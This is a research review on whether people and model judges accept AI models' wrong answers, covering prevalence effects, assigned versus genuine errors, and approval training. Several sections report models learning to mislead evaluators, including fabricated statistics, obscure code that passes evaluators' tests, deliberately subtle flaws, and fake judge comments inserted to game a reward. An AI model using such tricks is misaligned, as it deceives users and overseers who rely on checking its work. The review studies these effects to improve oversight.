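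Other studies differ on whether explanations make people accept more mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people detected fewer wrong answers when the explanations convinced them more. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people also had the evidence documents, and explanations did not increase their reliance on wrong answers.

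Explanations helped with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people overcame 47.5% of the AI's wrong predictions when they saw an explanation and 27.5% when they saw only the prediction. Those who saw explanations also agreed with more of its right predictions. A reader can check an LSAT argument against the text of the question, but a layperson has to trust most of the claims in an explanation about surgery or Lojban. This difference may explain much of the disagreement between the studies.

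Reviews of this literature sometimes confuse assigned wrong answers with models' own mistakes. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) picked a wrong option at random for each of 100 commonsense questions and asked GPT-4o to explain why it was plausible. People's ratings of those options rose by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people find explanations persuasive when a model's prediction is wrong. The study is useful evidence about assigned wrong answers, but no model predicted those options, and GPT-4o would probably have rejected many of them.

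### Comparing the acceptance rates

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT used passages from Wikipedia to judge whether claims were true and explain its verdicts. It was right about 78% of the claims. People who read a wrong explanation judged the claim correctly only 35% of the time, so they accepted 65% of ChatGPT's own mistakes.

The table puts these rates beside three from experiments with assigned wrong answers. All the judges were people.

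| Study | Where the wrong answers came from | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Share of answers that were wrong | What judges could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-3.5's own mistakes | 63% | 82% | 25% | Conversation with the model, about 7 minutes |
| Si and colleagues | ChatGPT's own mistakes | 65% | 87% | 22% | One explanation, about 1 minute |
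| Kim and colleagues, first study | ChatGPT's own mistakes | 69% | 97% | 28% | Conversation with the model, and sources if they asked |
| Kim and colleagues, second study | Assigned to ChatGPT | 83% | 78% | 50% | One explanation without sources, about 1 minute |
| Liu and colleagues | Assigned to Claude, with instructions to persuade | 46% | 89% | About 50% | Conversation with the model |
| Michael and colleagues | Assigned to GPT-4, with instructions to persuade | 13% | 74% | About 50% | Questions to the model, and verified quotations |

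Acceptance rates for models' own mistakes are close together, while those for assigned wrong answers range from 13% to 83%. The first three rates may be similar partly by coincidence, since the studies differ in almost every other respect and one has only 13 mistakes. The last three differ widely even though all are for assigned wrong answers, so a false acceptance rate depends a lot on things other than who picked the wrong answer.

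The choice of questions matters most in Kim and colleagues' second study, where people leaned towards the wrong answer before they read anything. Si and colleagues' claims came from a game in which players tried to write claims that would fool others. Michael and colleagues' judges could do better than either group partly because the quotations they saw were guaranteed to be in the story. Many of the judges were also competitive debaters, used to looking for weak points in an argument.

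The experiments also differ in the time and instructions they gave participants. People with seven minutes can test whether the model would say the same thing again, unlike people who spend a minute reading one explanation. Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the model was usually right, which encourages trust, whereas Kim and colleagues said nothing about Theta's accuracy. Participants in Liu and colleagues' quiz earned money for correct answers and saw a wrong answer on about half the questions, so they had a motive and an opportunity to become suspicious.

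Subtracting the errors people make without help removes some of the effect of question difficulty. In Si and colleagues' study, people without assistance were wrong on 51% of the claims that ChatGPT misjudged, and people who read its explanations were wrong on 65%, an increase of 14 points. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's deliberate persuasion raised the error rate by about 15 points. By this measure, ordinary explanations of real mistakes increased errors about as much as arguments written to mislead, although the raw acceptance rates are almost 20 points apart.

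That match is weak evidence because Si and colleagues had only 16 people in each group, so the true effect in their study could easily be 5 or 25 points rather than 14. The two studies also used different models, and Claude could answer objections, while Si and colleagues' participants read a fixed text. About half of Si and colleagues' participants would have been right without help, compared with 70% of the participants in Liu and colleagues' study, so ChatGPT had fewer people to mislead. Of those who would otherwise have been right, ChatGPT's explanations misled about 29%, and Claude's arguments misled about 21%.

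Kim and colleagues could compare assigned wrong answers with ChatGPT's own mistakes more cleanly using data they already have. Before constructing the explanations for their second study, they asked ChatGPT the plain questions. If it answered some of them wrongly, the explanations for those wrong answers defended mistakes it would have made by itself, and the other wrong-answer explanations defended answers it would not have given. The same participants judged both kinds under the same conditions. But with only 12 questions, one or two unusually misleading ones could decide the result.

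## How does the share of wrong answers in an experiment change the result?

In a balanced experiment, half the answers that judges see are wrong. In ordinary use, a model may be wrong one time in ten, or one time in a hundred. Judges who accept most of what they read will therefore accept far fewer wrong answers in ordinary use. They may also read less carefully, since they have less reason to look for errors when errors are rare.

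### Real mistakes at an artificial frequency

An experiment can balance right and wrong answers using a model's own mistakes instead of assigned ones. For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) collected answers that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, gave to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers had each participant judge four right answers and four wrong ones, so accepting every answer was no more accurate than guessing.

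The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems. They earned $0.25 for each correct judgement and were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The second also saw the full reasoning that R1 had written before answering, and the third also saw a summary of that reasoning. The fourth also read an explanation by a second model, DeepSeek V3, which the researchers had told to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth also read V3's arguments for and against the answer.

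| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% | 47% |
| R1's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% | 42% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% | 44% |
| Explanation for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 41% |

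The last column shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust, which is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate in the third column. The false acceptance rates are calculated from the study's figures for right answers and overall accuracy, and differ by about a point from those the researchers give elsewhere.

They concluded that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this is thin. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so each false acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the group that read R1's full reasoning judged just as accurately overall.

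Participants accepted 55% of the wrong answers when shown the reasoning that had led R1 to its mistakes, and 58% when shown explanations that V3 had been told to write for assigned answers. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that either kind of text was more convincing.

Participants were poor judges of which texts had helped them. When they said that R1's reasoning had helped them understand its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 67% when they said it hadn't helped. When people who couldn't solve a problem read the one-sided explanation, 54% of the answers they accepted were wrong, a slightly higher share than if they had accepted every answer.

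### From half wrong to one in a hundred

If *a* is the model's accuracy, *h* the acceptance rate for right answers and *f* still the false acceptance rate, the formula at the start of this report for the share of accepted answers that are wrong becomes

(1 − *a*)*f* / (*ah* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

With the one-sided explanation, judges accept 75.0% of right answers (*h*) and 58.4% of wrong ones (*f*). If a model is right 90% of the time, then out of a thousand answers, judges accept 675 of the 900 right ones and about 58 of the 100 wrong ones. So about 58 of the 733 accepted answers are wrong, or 8%. If *h* and *f* stay fixed, that share is 44% for a model that is right half the time and 0.8% for one that is right 99% of the time.

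Changing the share of wrong answers can also change which condition looks best. In the experiment, the arguments for and against led to slightly more correct judgements than the one-sided explanation (60% versus 58%). With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same acceptance rates would lead to 66% correct judgements for the two-sided arguments and 72% for the one-sided explanation. The one-sided explanation does better once the model is right more than about 61% of the time, because its advantage on right answers then outweighs its disadvantage on wrong ones.

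Both figures are lower than the 90% that someone would score by accepting every answer. People who knew how reliable the model was and wanted to maximize their bonus would therefore stop rejecting answers. Keeping *h* and *f* fixed means assuming that they would keep rejecting them at the same rates.

### People miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. They found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when a target is present 10% of the time or less.

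*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and separated two reasons why someone might miss more targets. With lower sensitivity, the person has become worse at telling targets from everything else. With a stricter criterion, the person can tell them apart as well as before but needs more evidence before reporting a target. When targets were rare, the criterion became much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations, and sensitivity didn't change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, since the largest effects came from small studies.

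If judges treat wrong answers as the targets, a stricter criterion means they need more evidence before rejecting an answer. They would then accept more right answers and more wrong ones, so both *h* and *f* would rise.

The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 together, so that half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in the normal workload than in the later reading.

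Caruso and colleagues found a smaller shift when people weren't told after every trial whether they were right. In some categorization tasks without this feedback, the shift reversed, and people put more items in the rare category. People who ask a model for advice often don't find out whether it was right, so the low-prevalence effect may be weaker for them than in the laboratory.

Knowing the rate may be enough to change people's answers, even without feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students received no feedback after the practice trials, but the experimenters told them the proportion of cancerous cells before each block. When the proportion was 10%, the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells.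 Taking a majority vote of seven students slightly increased the share missed, because a vote amplifies errors that most people make.

In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues kept the proportion of cancerous cells among the unlabelled images at 20% and changed only the feedback. The 290 participants, on a platform for labelling medical images, classified a mixture of unlabelled images and test images, and learned the right answer for the test images. When 20% of the test images were cancerous, participants missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the unlabelled images. When half the test images were cancerous, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Their impression of how common cancerous cells were changed their judgements.

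A balanced oversight experiment may similarly make judges more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use. But an argument differs from a picture, because someone reading a wrong answer has a claim to check and can miss the error through ignorance as well as inattention.

### When automated advice is usually right

Experiments with automated advice are closer to the question, and their results are mixed. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, had 193 people choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. A program recommended one of them. Its recommendations were correct on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others, and participants knew roughly how reliable it was.

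When the display showed how the program had calculated its scores, participants rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the less reliable program and 65% of those from the more reliable one, so *f* rose from 24% to 35%. With a less detailed display, reliability made no detectable difference, and the effect across both displays could be due to chance. Participants did trust the more reliable program more, and they made correct decisions about three seconds faster with it.

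In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) kept the error rate the same and changed what they told people about it. They asked 175 students to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue. An AI system suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 images and was wrong on 10, all of the same type. The researchers told one group that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure.

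| What the researchers said | Errors when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% |

The first two statements are equivalent, so part of the effect may come from the word "wrong", but the difference between those two groups could be chance. Only the gap between the first and third groups was statistically reliable, and only in the second half of the assisted images. The group that received no figure later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, so its members were misled even though they knew roughly how often the AI failed.

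The warning didn't make people reject more of the AI's right recommendations. This differs from a simple change in criterion, which would affect responses to both right and wrong recommendations, but the task was easy and people made few errors when the AI was right. In a later experiment, Vicente and Matute found that people given a general warning still made more errors with the AI than people who worked without the AI.

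Model judges respond to a stated error rate too. For *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs and gave it a tool for looking up the original figures. When they told it that the error rate was 3% when it was actually 30%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups on average. The wording of the prompt could therefore change how thoroughly a judge checks the same answers.

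People also respond to the errors they see, but perhaps not by enough. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn $0.50 for each success. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. At the success rates participants had seen, each use would have been worth an average of $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The bids therefore fell by 6 cents while the expected value fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so their bids may also reflect doubts about their own ability. The bids also measure willingness to use a tool, not acceptance of a particular wrong answer.

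Careful checking also pays less as errors become rarer. In the exam experiment, someone who identified every wrong answer would have earned 12.5 cents more per answer than someone who accepted everything. With a model that was right 99% of the time, the difference would be a quarter of a cent. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a general form of this problem, in which the cost of paying people to stay attentive grows without limit as the AI improves. It proposes adding "sentinel tasks", which reward effort however rarely the AI is wrong.

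### What carries over from a balanced experiment

Overall accuracy and the share of accepted answers that are wrong change with the error rate, but readers can recalculate them for a different rate if the researchers report *h* and *f* separately.

Whether *h* and *f* stay the same when the share of wrong answers changes depends on the judges. If rare errors change only the judges' criterion, as the search experiments suggest, sensitivity should stay about the same and both acceptance rates should rise. The usual measure of sensitivity, *d*′, is the difference between *h* and *f* after converting each to a position on the normal curve. The table below uses *d*′ to estimate what would happen if judges relaxed their criterion until they accepted 95% of right answers, a level chosen only for illustration. It compares the one-sided explanations with Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 consultancies,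 in which judges were much better at spotting wrong answers.

| | One-sided explanations | GPT-4 consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, balanced experiment | 58% | 13% |
| Wrong answers accepted, relaxed judges | 88% | 45% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong when the model is right 90% of the time, *f* and *h* fixed | 8% | 2% |
| The same, relaxed judges | 9% | 5% |

When judges can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, relaxing barely changes the share of their accepted answers that are wrong. For better judges, it more than doubles that share, because they have more of that ability to lose. A balanced experiment may therefore be most misleading about the protocols that do best in it.

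A judge's sensitivity may also change with the share of wrong answers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most missed rare targets to lapses of attention, and a judge who isn't paying attention can't tell good arguments from bad. A model that is right 99% of the time also makes different mistakes, probably on harder questions, than one that is right half the time. Recalculating R1's exam results can't show how convincing the more accurate model's mistakes would be.

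Researchers could measure how often people accept wrong answers at a realistic error rate, but if 1% of answers were wrong, they would need 20,000 judgements, which would take more than 3,000 hours at the pace of Khan and colleagues' judges. Adding a few known mistakes to people's normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, would take fewer extra hours, though the experiment would last months.

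Comparisons between two kinds of wrong answer are more robust than the acceptance rates. Suppose that judges in a balanced experiment accept 70% of a model's own mistakes and 40% of assigned wrong answers. If they relaxed their standards by the same amount as in the table, they would accept about 93% and 76%. The model's own mistakes would still be more convincing, but the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 17.

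## Can training on approval make a model's own mistakes more convincing?

Training on approval can make a model's own mistakes more convincing, but how much it does so in ordinary practice is uncertain. In the main experiment with people, by Wen and colleagues, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 18 to 24 percentage points after the training. A later re-examination found that on the reading questions, the model had rarely seen enough of the text to work out the right answer, so it could learn little except how to argue.

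### Why approval can reward a better-argued mistake

RLHF trains a model only to maximize the score from a reward model, an automatic stand-in for human raters, so it can reward an answer for looking right. Wen and colleagues expect the reward model to share the raters' weaknesses, such as a preference for assertive answers, which the trained model may learn to exploit.

If *a*, *h* and *f* are again the model's accuracy and the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, the share of its answers that judges approve is

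*ah* + (1 − *a*)*f*.

Suppose a model is right 50% of the time, and judges accept 65% of its right answers and 47% of its wrong ones. If its accuracy rose by 10 points, approval would rise by only 1.8 points, because judges already accept many of its wrong answers. If judges' acceptance of its wrong answers rose by 10 points instead, approval would rise by 5 points. At these acceptance rates, the gain in accuracy would raise approval more only if the model were already right more than 82% of the time. A more persuasive style that raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 10 points would raise approval by 10 points, however accurate the model was.

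Training on approval can make a model's own mistakes more convincing even if nobody tells the model to mislead. Roger has compared RLHF to open consultancy, where the model also picks its own answer.

### Wen and colleagues' criticism of earlier work

Wen and colleagues set two conditions for unintended sophistry. The reward, training data and prompt must all be innocuous, with nobody steering the model towards bad behaviour, and the output must mislead real people. They give the example of a boat in a video game that earned points by repeatedly circling and hitting the same target. Nobody had intended this, but it fails the second condition because it would not fool anyone who watched.

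"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" criticises many earlier studies for trying to learn about unintended sophistry by inducing misleading output on purpose and assuming that the findings would carry over. One team trained a model in the ordinary way but told it to deceive human judges subtly during testing. Another designed flawed rewards that led a model towards known forms of misleading behaviour. The same criticism applies to experiments with assigned wrong answers when they are used to predict how convincing real mistakes are.

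### The experiment

In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wen and colleagues trained two small open models with about seven billion parameters each. One, Llama 2, answered QuALITY questions by choosing between the right answer and the best distractor and arguing for its choice. They trained it separately with two reward models. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments in Khan and colleagues' experiments. The other, more general reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models.

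The other model, Deepseek-Coder, wrote programs for competition problems. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The correlation between this rule and evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63).

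The reading evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the story, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether they were judging the model before or after training. The researchers had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly during practice, including reading evaluators who agreed blindly with the model. Less carefully chosen judges might accept more mistakes.

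| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Verdicts that were wrong, before | Verdicts that were wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points, in the order of the table, while correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward.

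The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 in each setting. The reading questions had two options, so the model defended the same wrong answer both times. The rise must therefore come from the arguments, not from harder questions or more tempting options. This comparison is cleaner than the one between Kenton and colleagues' open and assigned consultancy.

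The rise in *f*, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve, may be somewhat smaller across all of the model's wrong answers. The approval rate and the evaluators' error rate add up to *a* + 2(1 − *a*)*f*, where *a* is the model's accuracy. If the model was right about half the time, the changes reported for the general reward imply that *f* rose by about 18 points instead of 23.5, which is still a large effect for one round of training.

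Reduced effort doesn't explain the rise in evaluators' errors either. Evaluators on the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the first reading reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% on the programs.

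Before training, the model's wrong arguments might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, they were more consistent and the invented evidence was more plausible. In a question about open-access publishing, the trained model made up economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. One of them passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its layout was clear enough for the evaluator to find the error.

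As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for correctness alone. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the approval reward was the main cause of the larger rise, at least for these models.

### A probe that caught only induced flaws

The study also tested whether a method for detecting induced flaws would work on the model's own mistakes. Other researchers had built a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity, to detect flawed code from a model trained to write it when a trigger appeared. They recorded the model's activity when it wrote that it was a helpful AI and when it wrote that it wasn't, then scored programs using the difference.

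The probe reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen flawed program higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Wen and colleagues replaced the simple comparison with a small neural network and tried many settings, but the probe did little better than guessing on the model they had trained.

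This is what we would expect if the probe had learned to detect when a model switches into a special mode for writing bad code. A model that writes a wrong program while trying to earn a reward may have no such mode, and may not detect that the program is wrong. Other probes might still work, since the researchers tried only one family of methods on one small model. But success on induced flaws is weak evidence that a detector will catch a model's own mistakes.

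### Faults in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment and reported their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (published online in December 2025 and presented at ICLR in 2026). When they reran the reading experiment with the general reward and the original code, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had reported. But in each run the trained model chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B on 88.5% of questions.

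The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories used in training, and 86.4% of those used for validation, did not. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but never the story, so it could not check quotations.

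In the approval formula, these faults hold *a* at about one half, so the model can gain approval only by arguing more persuasively. A model that always answers B and then looks for reasons is also much like an assigned consultant, because its answer doesn't depend on the story, it is wrong about half the time, and its only real task is to make a case. If the model that evaluators judged behaved as it did in the reruns, many of its wrong answers were not mistakes in the usual sense, because it would have answered B whatever the story said.

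For the general reward, Chandna and colleagues then corrected the faults. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can take in a whole story, had it reason before answering, and showed the story to the reward model as well. Accuracy now rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%.

They also tested the shortened stories with the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the full stories account for most of the improvement. But the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This test doesn't support their summary's claim that the missing text entirely explains that pattern, because the newer model or prompts removed it even with the shortened stories.

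They did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's remaining mistakes would be. A model can become both more accurate and more persuasive. Suppose accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, *f* still rose from 47% to 70%, and judges accepted 75% of right answers throughout. The share of accepted answers that were wrong would fall from 39% to 27%. Users would be better off overall, although the remaining mistakes would be harder to catch.

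The programming experiment had milder problems. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not repeat the training without these limits.

### The original authors' reply

Chandna and colleagues published their criticism alongside a reply from Wen and colleagues, who describe the trained model as a model organism, one built to show a problem so that researchers can study it. Wen and colleagues say that flaws in the reward were part of the design. Nobody had prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, a hackable reward doesn't make the resulting deception of people intentional, because there is a large gap between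 the reward model's flaws and real evaluators.

In their reply, Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic. They say that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may still do so. They withheld the story from the reward model because real people with little time can't check a long article either, and because earlier debate experiments had also withheld the story from the judge. They conclude that "intentionality is a spectrum" and stand by the word "unintended", but accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

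The defence of the reward model is only partly convincing. In the earlier debate experiments, judges who couldn't read the story had verified quotations and could question the experts or hear an opponent. The reward model had none of this help. The human evaluators in this study could consult the story, so the reward model was more limited than the people it stood in for. Evaluators' shortage of time also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. The original paper mentioned neither limitation, and readers took its result to be about standard training. *The Policy Cliff*, for example, published before the re-examination, cites it as confirmation that RLHF can push a model into a persuasive but inaccurate style.

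The reading experiment still shows that evaluators accepted arguments for the same wrong answers far more often after training than before, but it no longer shows that ordinary training would have this effect, because a developer would normally make sure the model could read the text it was answering questions about. The programming result is stronger, though its reward was a rule the researchers wrote based on how people check code, not a model of people's approval. It is good evidence that a model rewarded for passing a superficial check will produce mistakes that get past people who check in the same way.

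### Training a model to write convincing wrong solutions

Researchers can also train a model to be convincing when it is assigned to give wrong answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely they were to be correct. The prover earned a reward for correct, convincing solutions in its helpful role and for wrong, convincing ones in its "sneaky" role, where its prompt told it to introduce a subtle flaw without pointing it out.

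In each round, the researchers trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, trained the prover against it, and added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's next training set. Because the sneaky prover is rewarded for wrong solutions, this training can remove some of the handicap that honesty training creates when a model is assigned a wrong answer.

The flaws became subtler. An early sneaky solution about the length of three exams added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. In a later one, about the cost of painting some rooms, the only mistake was dividing 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the people in the problem bought one can of paint too many. When GPT-4 rated small portions of the solutions, the lowest rating stayed very low, but the average rose from round to round. The solutions still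 had a detectable flaw, but in a smaller part of the text.

The evidence on people is much weaker for the sneaky prover than for the helpful one. In the main study, 75 people judged nearly 16,000 solutions, with 45 seconds for each, and became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions as its training went on. Only a pilot study tested people on the sneaky prover's solutions. Its ten participants had a minute per solution and labelled a fairly high share correctly, but that share fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice would have hidden some of the decline and tiredness would have exaggerated it.

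The same pilot included a prover with no assigned role, which the researchers rewarded only for convincing the verifier, a setup closer to RLHF. People's accuracy on its solutions did not change significantly across three rounds. Taken at face value, these results suggest that a model's solutions became harder for people to judge when it was trained to be wrong, but not when it was trained only to convince. The pilot is too small and flawed to settle this, though. Its verifier also kept learning from the prover's tricks, whereas Wen and colleagues left their rewards fixed.

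Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover on correctness alone, as Wen and colleagues had done in their control. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, probably because nothing rewarded the model for being readable. People judged them less accurately and more slowly. Training can therefore make mistakes harder to catch even when it doesn't reward approval.

### Newer models and model judges

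The more recent experiments use model judges, so they can't show how convincing the mistakes would be to people, but they do show that the effect appears without the faults of the reading experiment. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics problems, with a judge model's opinion of each solution as the only reward. The judge saw the whole problem and the solution but not the official answer. Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of right answers at the start. The table gives the results for the larger of the two trained models (1.5 billion parameters), with judges from the same family.

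| Size of judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, late in training | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56% | 98% | 61% | 43% |
| 3 billion | 36% | 78% | 61% | 59% |
| 7 billion | 22% | 54% | 61% | 61% |

Across the 12 pairings of model and judge, judges accepted between 16% and 56% of the models' wrong answers before training and between 47% and 99% late in training. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points in any pairing. With the smallest judge, some of the increase in accepted wrong answers could come from questions that the model answered correctly before training and later got wrong. With the largest judge, accuracy didn't change, so the mistakes themselves probably became more convincing.

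The mistakes were often ordinary. In one solution that the largest judge accepted, every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. A person who spent a minute checking would probably notice this, so Wang's false acceptance rates don't show how often people would be fooled.

Larger judges of the same family were harder to fool, but judges of the same size also differed. For the smaller trained model, Wang found that false acceptance reached 47% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and 89% with a judge of the same size from another family.

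Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used much stronger models. They trained a model of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the truth. The judge was therefore almost certainly accepting a growing share of wrong answers.

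Some of the trained model's tricks would not work on people, such as inserting fake comments from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared problems flawed, and these tricks seem more likely to work on a hurried person. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

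It helped to have a second copy of the model criticize each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy then peaked at about 75% and stayed there for much longer than without a critic. A model rewarded for correct answers reached 77%. The critics needed a word limit, because without one they won nearly every time by writing at length.

In a small test within the same experiments, the researchers told the model to give a wrong final answer, then trained it on the judge's approval as before. At first it obeyed, but clumsily. It made unexplained leaps and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because correct solutions won approval more easily. With a weakened judge, this took about 20% of the training, and the model started learning to exploit the judge only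 afterward. The mistakes that fooled the judge best therefore came from training on approval, after the instruction to be wrong had stopped having any effect. The assigned mistakes might also have become more convincing if the reward had favored them, as it did for the sneaky prover.

Two other studies measured how training on approval changes what models write, but not how often judges accept wrong answers. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models earned a reward only for shifting a listener's belief. Against stubborn listeners, which were also models, invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more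 than six after 100 training steps. That study's reward and task don't resemble ordinary RLHF, so six is probably a poor estimate for chatbots in general use. But an invented claim is the same kind of evidence that misled the evaluator of the open-access question, and a reader without the source can't easily tell it from a real one.

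## Are planted errors harder to catch than a model's own?

In the best-known comparison, people found planted errors harder to catch than a model's own, but the researchers had collected only model mistakes that somebody had already noticed. In a closely matched 2026 experiment, which used an automatic test to identify the model's mistakes, model reviewers missed planted errors less often than the model's own.

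Researchers who study code review and solution checking, like those who study persuasion, can either insert an error into a sound solution, so that they know exactly where it is, or collect solutions that a model got wrong. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of work on detecting models' false statements, calls the first kind of error synthetic and the second natural. Semi-natural errors fall in between, because they are genuine but come from conditions chosen to make errors likely.

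Reviewers in these studies judge a flawed solution that nobody argues for. The way researchers select errors affects how hard those errors are to catch, and this should be as true of rationales as of programs. The catch rates don't carry over to persuasion experiments, because reviewers are usually looking for errors and can't question anyone who might defend the program or concede a point. A reviewer can also reject a program for a flaw that isn't there, which counts as a catch unless someone checks the reason.

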